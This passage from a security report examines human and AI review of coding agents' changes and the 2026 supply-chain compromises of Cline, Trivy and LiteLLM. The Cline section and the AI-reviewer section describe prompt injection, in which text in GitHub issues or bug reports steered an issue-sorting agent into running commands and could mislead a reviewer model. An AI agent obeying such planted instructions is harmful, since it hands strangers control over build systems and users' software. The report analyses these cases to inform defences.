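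Many projects would not know which changes to scrutinise, because much agent work is undisclosed. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) counts 27,842 pull requests from "silent" agents and 10,779 from disclosed ones. All were for infrastructure code, the scripts that set up servers and networks. A rule that applied only to labelled agent work would have missed 72 per cent of these pull requests. Projects merged 87 per cent of those from silent agents and 76 per cent of those from disclosed agents. Much of that gap comes from differences between projects, since within the same project people's pull requests did better than either group's.

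When people review agents' code, they seem to put effort into it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The analysis leaves out changes that nobody discussed, and the extra rounds could mean either closer reading or worse code.

Approved changes can still contain faults. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human merges in the same projects. If 10 per cent of human merges needed a fix, about 15 per cent of agents' merges would. The agents' pull requests that later needed fixing looked much like the others when merged, so a reviewer would have had trouble knowing which to check more closely.

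### Permission prompts and habit

People also approve agents' work in smaller pieces. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That rate alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to larger decisions, though they may reject a safe plan because they want a different one.

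In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, and the testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker, a classifier that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, and did not get worse as sessions went on.

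Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with the checker. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so an engineer at work might well do better than 13.6 per cent. The result is also weak evidence about how a release manager who approves one model a month would perform. It is more relevant to the billing team's engineer, who may approve dozens of the coding agent's commands in an afternoon.

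### An agent as a trusted robot

If people review little, a team might consider letting software take over some of the approvals. SLSA's nearest category for such software is the "trusted robot", whose identity and codebase nobody can influence alone.

A coding agent can meet some of these requirements. The team can confine it to one folder and give it an account that no single developer can log in to. Bashi AI's agents did not have such an account. The codebase requirement is harder to meet, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its system prompt and the instruction files it reads. The team could require two people to approve changes to the prompt and the files, but not changes to a rented model.

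Even an agent that never changed would follow instructions from whoever started it. One engineer could tell it to leave phone numbers in the training data, and it might do so while working exactly as designed. SLSA's definition covers influence over a robot's code but not its instructions, so such an agent might meet it on a literal reading, but would not give the protection the definition seems intended to provide.

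An AI reviewer is a better candidate for trusted robot status because it can apply the same instructions to every change and need not follow the author's, although the author still writes much of what it reads. But even with that status, its approval would not count towards two-party review, because SLSA counts only approvals from people. A team that accepted an AI's approval as the second of the two would be relying on the exception for robots, and should tell its customers that it is.

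### An AI reviewer as the second party

Since 1 September 2026, GitHub has let administrators allow Copilot's code review to submit approvals that count towards a project's required approvals, as announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new changes cancel Copilot's approval just as they would a person's.

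A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including those from its own coding agent. GitHub did not say in the September announcement whether Copilot's approval could count towards the required approvals on that agent's pull requests. If it can, an engineer could ask Copilot for a change and have Copilot give the one required approval, with no second person involved. A team should test this before turning the feature on.

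The volume of code is one argument for AI approval. Anthropic reports merging over 30,000 changes a day, according to Manji. At five minutes each, reading them would take 2,500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 300 people. Intercom, a customer-service software company that lets AI approve pull requests, argues that small, fast releases are safer because engineers can spot a problem and undo it while they still remember the change. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* gives an average of 12 minutes from merging code to running it. The argument is reasonable when faults are accidental. It is weaker for the billing team's training data, where a bad change has no visible effect until the next model, or for a change that leaks customers' records, which nobody can undo.

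AI reviewers also find defects that people miss. In May 2026 kernel developers argued about Sashiko, an AI reviewer that had begun adding the kernel's Reviewed-by line to patches it found no fault with. Guenter Roeck, a maintainer, wrote that it had found many real bugs, including some in patches that people had already reviewed, and that he trusted its feedback significantly more than human reviews. Elsewhere in the thread, one developer said 80 to 90 per cent of its findings were false alarms and another participant replied that 80 to 90 per cent were true, though neither gave a count.

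Approving is a different job from finding bugs, however, because a maintainer can check a reported bug, but a bare "looks good" gives them nothing to check. A message in the same discussion makes this point and adds that human reviewers build a record over time, whereas the quality of Sashiko's reviews depends on which model is running and how much computing it gets. A team could partly address this by recording the model and settings with each approval and measuring how many planted faults the reviewer catches.

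Shared blind spots are a more serious objection. Suppose a human reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults. If a second reviewer also misses 20 per cent, independently of the first, 4 per cent get through both reviews. If the second misses exactly the same faults, 20 per cent still get through. According to GitHub's settings guide, Copilot's code review checks the Copilot coding agent's work by default, so one company supplies both the author and the reviewer. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, accepts that a reviewer with a fresh context may be less biased towards confirming the author's reasoning, but argues that this does not make it organisationally independent.

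People and AI systems may share blind spots too. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers refused 6 of these, but would have refused about 16 (13.6 per cent) if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to catch. Two AI reviewers built on the same model probably share more blind spots than a person and a classifier do, so a team that wants AI review should at least use a model from a different supplier than the model that wrote the code.

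Using a different model as the reviewer does not help if an attacker's text reaches both models. A stranger might use a bug report to persuade the coding agent to weaken the cleaning script, and the agent might then quote the report in its pull request, exposing the reviewer to the same instructions. The team could show the reviewer only the code, but code comments can contain instructions too, and the reviewer would lose the description it needs to judge whether the change does what someone wanted. A human reviewer reads the same text and may also believe it, but is unlikely to follow an order addressed to software.

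Finally, nobody can hold an AI reviewer responsible. Konstantin Ryabitsev objected to Reviewed-by lines from the AI reviewer Sashiko because adding one's name means accepting a "binding responsibility" for the change, and because the kernel's tools often copy later questions about the code to the address in the line. Corbet (2026) recalled in *Re: Stop false review statements* that he had human reviewers in mind when he wrote the definition of Reviewed-by, and suggested "Scanned-by" instead. In an earlier reply, Greg KH (2026) preferred a plain sentence that the tools would not pick up. Sashiko's operator paused the lines while the discussion continued. A company could name an employee to answer for its AI reviewer, but if that employee also requested the change, one person would still be responsible for both the request and the review.

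Anthropic's Claude Code team still reviews critical changes by hand and increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers", according to notes by the programmer Simon Willison. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, also from Anthropic, reserves human review for regulated and critical code.

The billing team could similarly divide approval rights by file path. It could let Copilot approve changes to documentation, but not to the system prompt, the threshold, the training configuration or the cleaning script. For those, the team could require an AI review as well as the human one, so that either reviewer could block the change.

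The human reviewer's time would then be best spent on what the AI is least likely to do. Both engineers Manji surveyed said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values, and added little when they only read the code or confirmed the automatic test results. One had run a test five times and seen it fail three times, although it had passed in the automatic run. For the phone-number change, the release manager could run the new script on fifty invented conversations and check whether any phone numbers are left.

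## The Cline and LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Review protects customers only if every release has to pass it. In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, using a token that let them publish without anyone's approval. An attacker did much the same to LiteLLM in March. The October attack on LiteLLM used stolen identities to pass the company's approval process.

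### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline's users submit bug reports and requests as GitHub issues. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to read and respond to each new issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. Its GitHub permissions allowed it to read the code and write on issues, but not to change the code.

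However, the agent shared a file cache with a more powerful job, which published a test version of Cline every night. Someone who took control of the agent could plant files in the cache for the nightly job to load. An attacker used a similar weakness against TanStack three months later.

| Party | Right on paper | What it could affect in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user | Open an issue | What the agent did next |
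| Issue-sorting agent | Read code, write on issues, run commands | Files that the nightly job loaded |
| Nightly job | Publish test versions | Ordinary releases as well |

The last row is the least obvious. Khan (2026), the security researcher who found the flaw, points out in *Clinejection* that giving the nightly job its own tokens would not have limited the damage. The two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, not to one product. On npm, Cline released its nightly and ordinary versions as the same package. In both cases, a token for the nightly version could also publish the ordinary one.

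Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval. That rule was part of Cline's own workflow and npm did not enforce it, so anyone who used the token outside that workflow could publish a release without approval.

GitLab's rule, which limits an agent to the rights it shares with the person using it, would have helped only partly. A stranger has almost no rights in Cline's repository, so an agent working for a stranger would have had almost none either. But GitHub lets every job in a repository use the cache, and cache access wasn't on any list of permissions. It would be safer for the billing team, whose coding agent also reads bug reports, to run the agent on a machine that shares nothing with the training job.

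### The token that Cline missed

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, followed up three times over the next five weeks, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing tokens. It correctly replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but somebody deleted the wrong token at npm. The npm page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

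Cline had a second chance to find the mistake. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline credentials for npm and one of the extension stores. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token. Trying the old npm token would have shown that it still worked. Cline now requires staff to test revoked credentials directly, not just check a dashboard.

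At 11.26 UTC on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0, which installed the legitimate open-source program OpenClaw without asking the user. The security company StepSecurity detected the suspicious release 14 minutes later, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), but Cline did not publish a corrected version until 19.23. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data. The harm was small because the intruder chose a harmless program, but they could have used the same token to deliver a harmful one.

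The agent was the likely route to the token, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that the method of theft remains publicly unconfirmed. Khan tested the flaw only on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instructions in every attempt. Khan also noticed suspicious failures in Cline's real nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. Cline nevertheless calls an agent that reads untrusted text and can run commands in a build system "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which would let them run commands there themselves.

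Cline now publishes to npm only through short-lived tokens. An Endor Labs researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) gave the usual advice to forbid ordinary tokens and watch for missing attestations. Checking for missing attestations would have exposed Cline's bad release only if earlier releases had carried them. Cline says its releases have carried attestations since version 2.4.0.

### A security scanner as the way in

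Aqua Security's Trivy checks software for known vulnerabilities, and many projects run it automatically in their pipelines. In late February 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP stole a privileged token from Trivy's release system. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* (2026) found that the team had missed some, so the group still had access.

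TeamPCP returned on 19 March, using a token that, according to Akamai (2026), it had stolen three weeks earlier. It published a malicious version of the Trivy scanner through Trivy's service account. It also moved version tags on a companion tool to malicious code (75 of 76 tags, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*). SLSA's Source track forbids such moves. Projects that ran the altered tools exposed any secrets the tools could access.

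LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in a security testing job. Boost Security counted over 230 secrets available to that job, including credentials for PyPI, GitHub, cloud services and production databases. A few entries on the published list look like ordinary settings, but a scanner has no use for most of the others. Under least privilege, it could only have read the code and perhaps downloaded a list of known flaws.

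At 10.39 UTC on 24 March, an attacker uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by another. Both collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. PyPI required only a valid credential for an upload, so the attacker could bypass LiteLLM's pipeline and all its checks.

Accounts differ on how the attacker got that credential. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the theft to Trivy without qualification, whereas LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes Trivy was the source. Boost Security looked at logs from the testing job and found that every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March had installed a clean version of the scanner. If Trivy was the route, the malicious version probably ran somewhere else, perhaps on a developer's computer. Removing the secrets from the testing job would not have protected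 a computer that also held them.

### What one account could do in twelve minutes

The attacker also controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive. At 11.48 UTC a researcher posted a warning about the malicious package on LiteLLM's GitHub page, and at 12.49 the attacker used the executive's account to close it. Boost Security found from GitHub's public record of events that the account then made 70 private repositories public between 12.58 and 13.01, including some for customers' live systems.

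GitHub did not require anyone else to approve any of this. Two-party review applies to code changes, but closing a security warning or publishing a private repository is an administrative action that one person with enough rights can usually take alone. The same problem came up again at LiteLLM in October.

LiteLLM says that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, when it blocked further downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine itself and received its first report 79 minutes after the upload, when the packages would already have been gone by LiteLLM's account. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute. The rate was this high, nearly half the package's normal rate, because many users' software automatically fetches the newest version.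 LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components.

PyPI therefore advises developers to set their tools to ignore any package newer than, for example, three days. A three-hour delay would have been enough in this case. Because a delay also holds up urgent security fixes, PyPI recommends having a way to find and install those sooner.

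The wider damage is harder to measure, since stolen credentials may go unused for months. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the March releases "may have exposed" credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, though exposed credentials were not necessarily used.

LiteLLM stopped all releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials and hired Google's Mandiant unit to investigate. On 30 March it resumed releases through a new pipeline. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated environments for tests, a separate repository for releases, and trusted publishing in place of long-lived PyPI credentials. With no such credentials to steal, an attacker would have to go through the pipeline.

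### The key that leaked in May

On 27 May 2026 somebody at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to the company's copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly and overwrote the file, but anyone could have copied the key while it was public. The company also listed the exposed keys for revocation, but Wang reports that nobody revoked the master key. This was the third incomplete revocation of the year in this series of attacks, after those at Cline and Trivy.

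The company had given the platform a GitHub token so that the platform's agents could file pull requests. The token came from the personal login of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, not from a service account, and nobody had limited what it could do. The platform therefore stored a credential with every right the owner had, although the agents only needed to propose changes.

This was the most dangerous form of the borrowed-token arrangement. GitHub's website asks owners to confirm their identity again before some sensitive actions, but GitHub does not ask this of someone using a token like this one, which it issues after the second login check.

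An attacker first used the master key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The agents seem to have done nothing wrong, and LiteLLM's account of the incident includes no prompt injection. The attacker wanted the credential that the company had stored for the agents.

The times below come mostly from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) and are in UTC.

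| Date and time | Event | Identity the attacker used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October | Enters the agent platform and copies the owner's token | Master key |
| 10 October, 22.11 to 22.12 | Runs jobs that send out two engineers' tokens | Owner |
| 21 October, 10.08 to 11.08 | Overrides the protection on the release repository and changes the source of the code | Owner |
| 21 October, by 11.39 | Starts the release | One stolen token |
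| 21 October, by 11.39 | Approves the release | A different stolen token |
| 21 October, 11.39 to 11.40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 to PyPI | None needed |
| 21 October, 11.46 | The pipeline publishes Docker images | None needed |
| 21 October, 11.53 to 11.54 | Deletes records of the release runs | Not disclosed |

LiteLLM's repositories made the engineers' tokens, among other secrets, available to automated jobs. The attacker wrote new jobs on temporary branches, ran them under the owner's name and deleted their records minutes later. The attacker also took tokens for other internal systems, and looked mainly for keys that give paid access to AI models. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran*, independently found traces of these jobs for the security company Socket. LiteLLM had 11 days in which an alert about deleted job records might have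 exposed the intruder.

### The approval that held and the approval that did not

With three people's tokens, the attacker could propose a change under one name and approve it under another. The attacker planned to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from a look-alike repository owned by "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". LiteLLM had strictly limited who could approve changes to the release repository, and the attacker could not get the change accepted.

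This is evidence in favour of restricted approvals. They stopped an attacker who held one owner's token and two maintainers' tokens, until the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and push the change directly. GitHub recorded the override but did not prevent it.

LiteLLM's normal procedure required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it. A remote attacker could not have used that account with a stolen token. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that it could publish bug fixes more often, allowing any engineer to approve a release that another had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang does not say whether the attacker knew about the change.

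A stricter rule might not have prevented the attack. LiteLLM points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax the rule or remove it. The company believes the attacker used two identities instead because changing another setting would have left more traces in the logs.

That explanation is plausible, though it may overstate how much the logs would have helped. The attacker had already overridden one protection between about 3 and 4 a.m. Pacific time that morning, and LiteLLM did not learn of the attack until shortly before 6. A second override might have gone unnoticed too. But each extra setting an attacker has to change could trigger an automatic alarm, if the company has one that reaches staff overnight. Keeping the device rule would probably have made the attack slower and easier to notice, but not impossible.

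The two engineers' approvals were also less independent than they looked. Automated jobs in the company's repositories could access both tokens, and anyone with the owner's token could start such a job. The tokens therefore shared a store, as in the earlier calculation, so the second approval added little.

### A signed release from the genuine pipeline

Customers had few warning signs. In a later post, LiteLLM wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so anyone who sensibly checked for a signature in March would have found a valid one.

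Trusted publishing had worked as intended, ensuring that only the right pipeline could publish. But October's attack shows that a compromised developer account can still be used to publish a malicious package if it has enough power over the pipeline. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, overstates the protection when it describes a project that publishes to PyPI only through this method, "meaning a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package". PyPI was more careful after the March attack. It recommended requiring a review from a GitHub account before each release, and said only that this would set a higher bar.

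A stronger design would put at least one rule where the owner of the GitHub account could not change it. gittuf can do this by requiring several signatures to change a rule, with the signing keys kept off GitHub. The login tokens that the attacker is known to have stolen could not by themselves produce those signatures. Alternatively, if LiteLLM had used in-toto, kept the key for its layout offline, and named the genuine repository in that layout as the only permitted source, a customer's check should have failed on the look-alike. Both defences would work only if the customer or the pipeline ran the check, and if a team hurrying to release fixes had not stored its signing keys with its tokens.

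### Downloads and the first response

A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12.06 UTC, 26 minutes after the release. LiteLLM says it learned of the attack shortly before 13.00. PyPI blocked the package at 13.23, about an hour and three-quarters after its release. The Docker images stayed up until 14.20 because the company first had to wake the people who had access to them.

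That delay came from restricting a right to a few people. LiteLLM could have avoided it, without letting more people publish, by giving whoever was on call the right to withdraw a release and nothing else, much like the billing team's emergency account.

The security company Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense. When Martin wrote, on 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

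Fewer people downloaded the October release than the March releases, but this is weak evidence that LiteLLM's new pipeline had reduced the harm, because PyPI and Wiz may count downloads differently and the October release was available for less time. It is also unclear whether the same people were responsible for both attacks. Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group later linked to the March attack, but the October attacker has not been identified.

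Once LiteLLM knew of the compromise, it locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account, which it was confident the attacker had not reached and temporarily made the owner. It then assumed that the attacker had all of the company's credentials and began revoking them, including those it had no evidence anyone had stolen. This policy seems reasonable given Cline's experience with a single missed token, though a company with more systems might take weeks to carry it out.

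Most of what outsiders know about the October attack comes from LiteLLM. The company admitted that some of its early updates were wrong, and two days after the attack it published a detailed account that included its own mistakes. Socket's findings support LiteLLM's account of 10 October, but outsiders cannot easily check the attacker's failed attempts, including the blocked change to the release repository.

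### Which controls would have helped

The first two columns below summarise the published accounts, including the unproven link between Cline's agent and the stolen token. The last two columns are inferences, because nobody has repeated these attacks with the controls in place.

| Incident | Identity failure | Control that would probably have stopped it | What that control would not have stopped |
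|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, February: the agent | Any GitHub user could steer an agent that shared files with a release job | Running the agent where it shares nothing with release jobs | A stranger making the agent post false or harmful comments |
| Cline, February: the token | Cline deleted the wrong token, and the exposed one could publish alone | Testing that the old token no longer worked | A release made before Cline knew of the theft |
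| Trivy, March | The team replaced only some of its stolen credentials | Replacing all of them and testing the old ones | Misuse between the theft and its discovery |
| LiteLLM, March | A stored credential could publish directly to PyPI | Trusted publishing, with ordinary tokens forbidden | An attacker who controls the pipeline, as in October |
| LiteLLM, October: the master key | Nobody revoked a key that the company knew had leaked | Revoking it in May | Theft of the owner's token through some other flaw in the platform |
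| LiteLLM, October: the agents' access | Agents that only proposed changes used an owner's token | A separate account that could only propose changes | Harmful proposals that a reviewer accepts |
| LiteLLM, October: the release | Stolen tokens could both start and approve a release, and the owner's token could change the rules | Approval on a physical device, under a rule that no single owner can change | An approver who is deceived about what the release contains |
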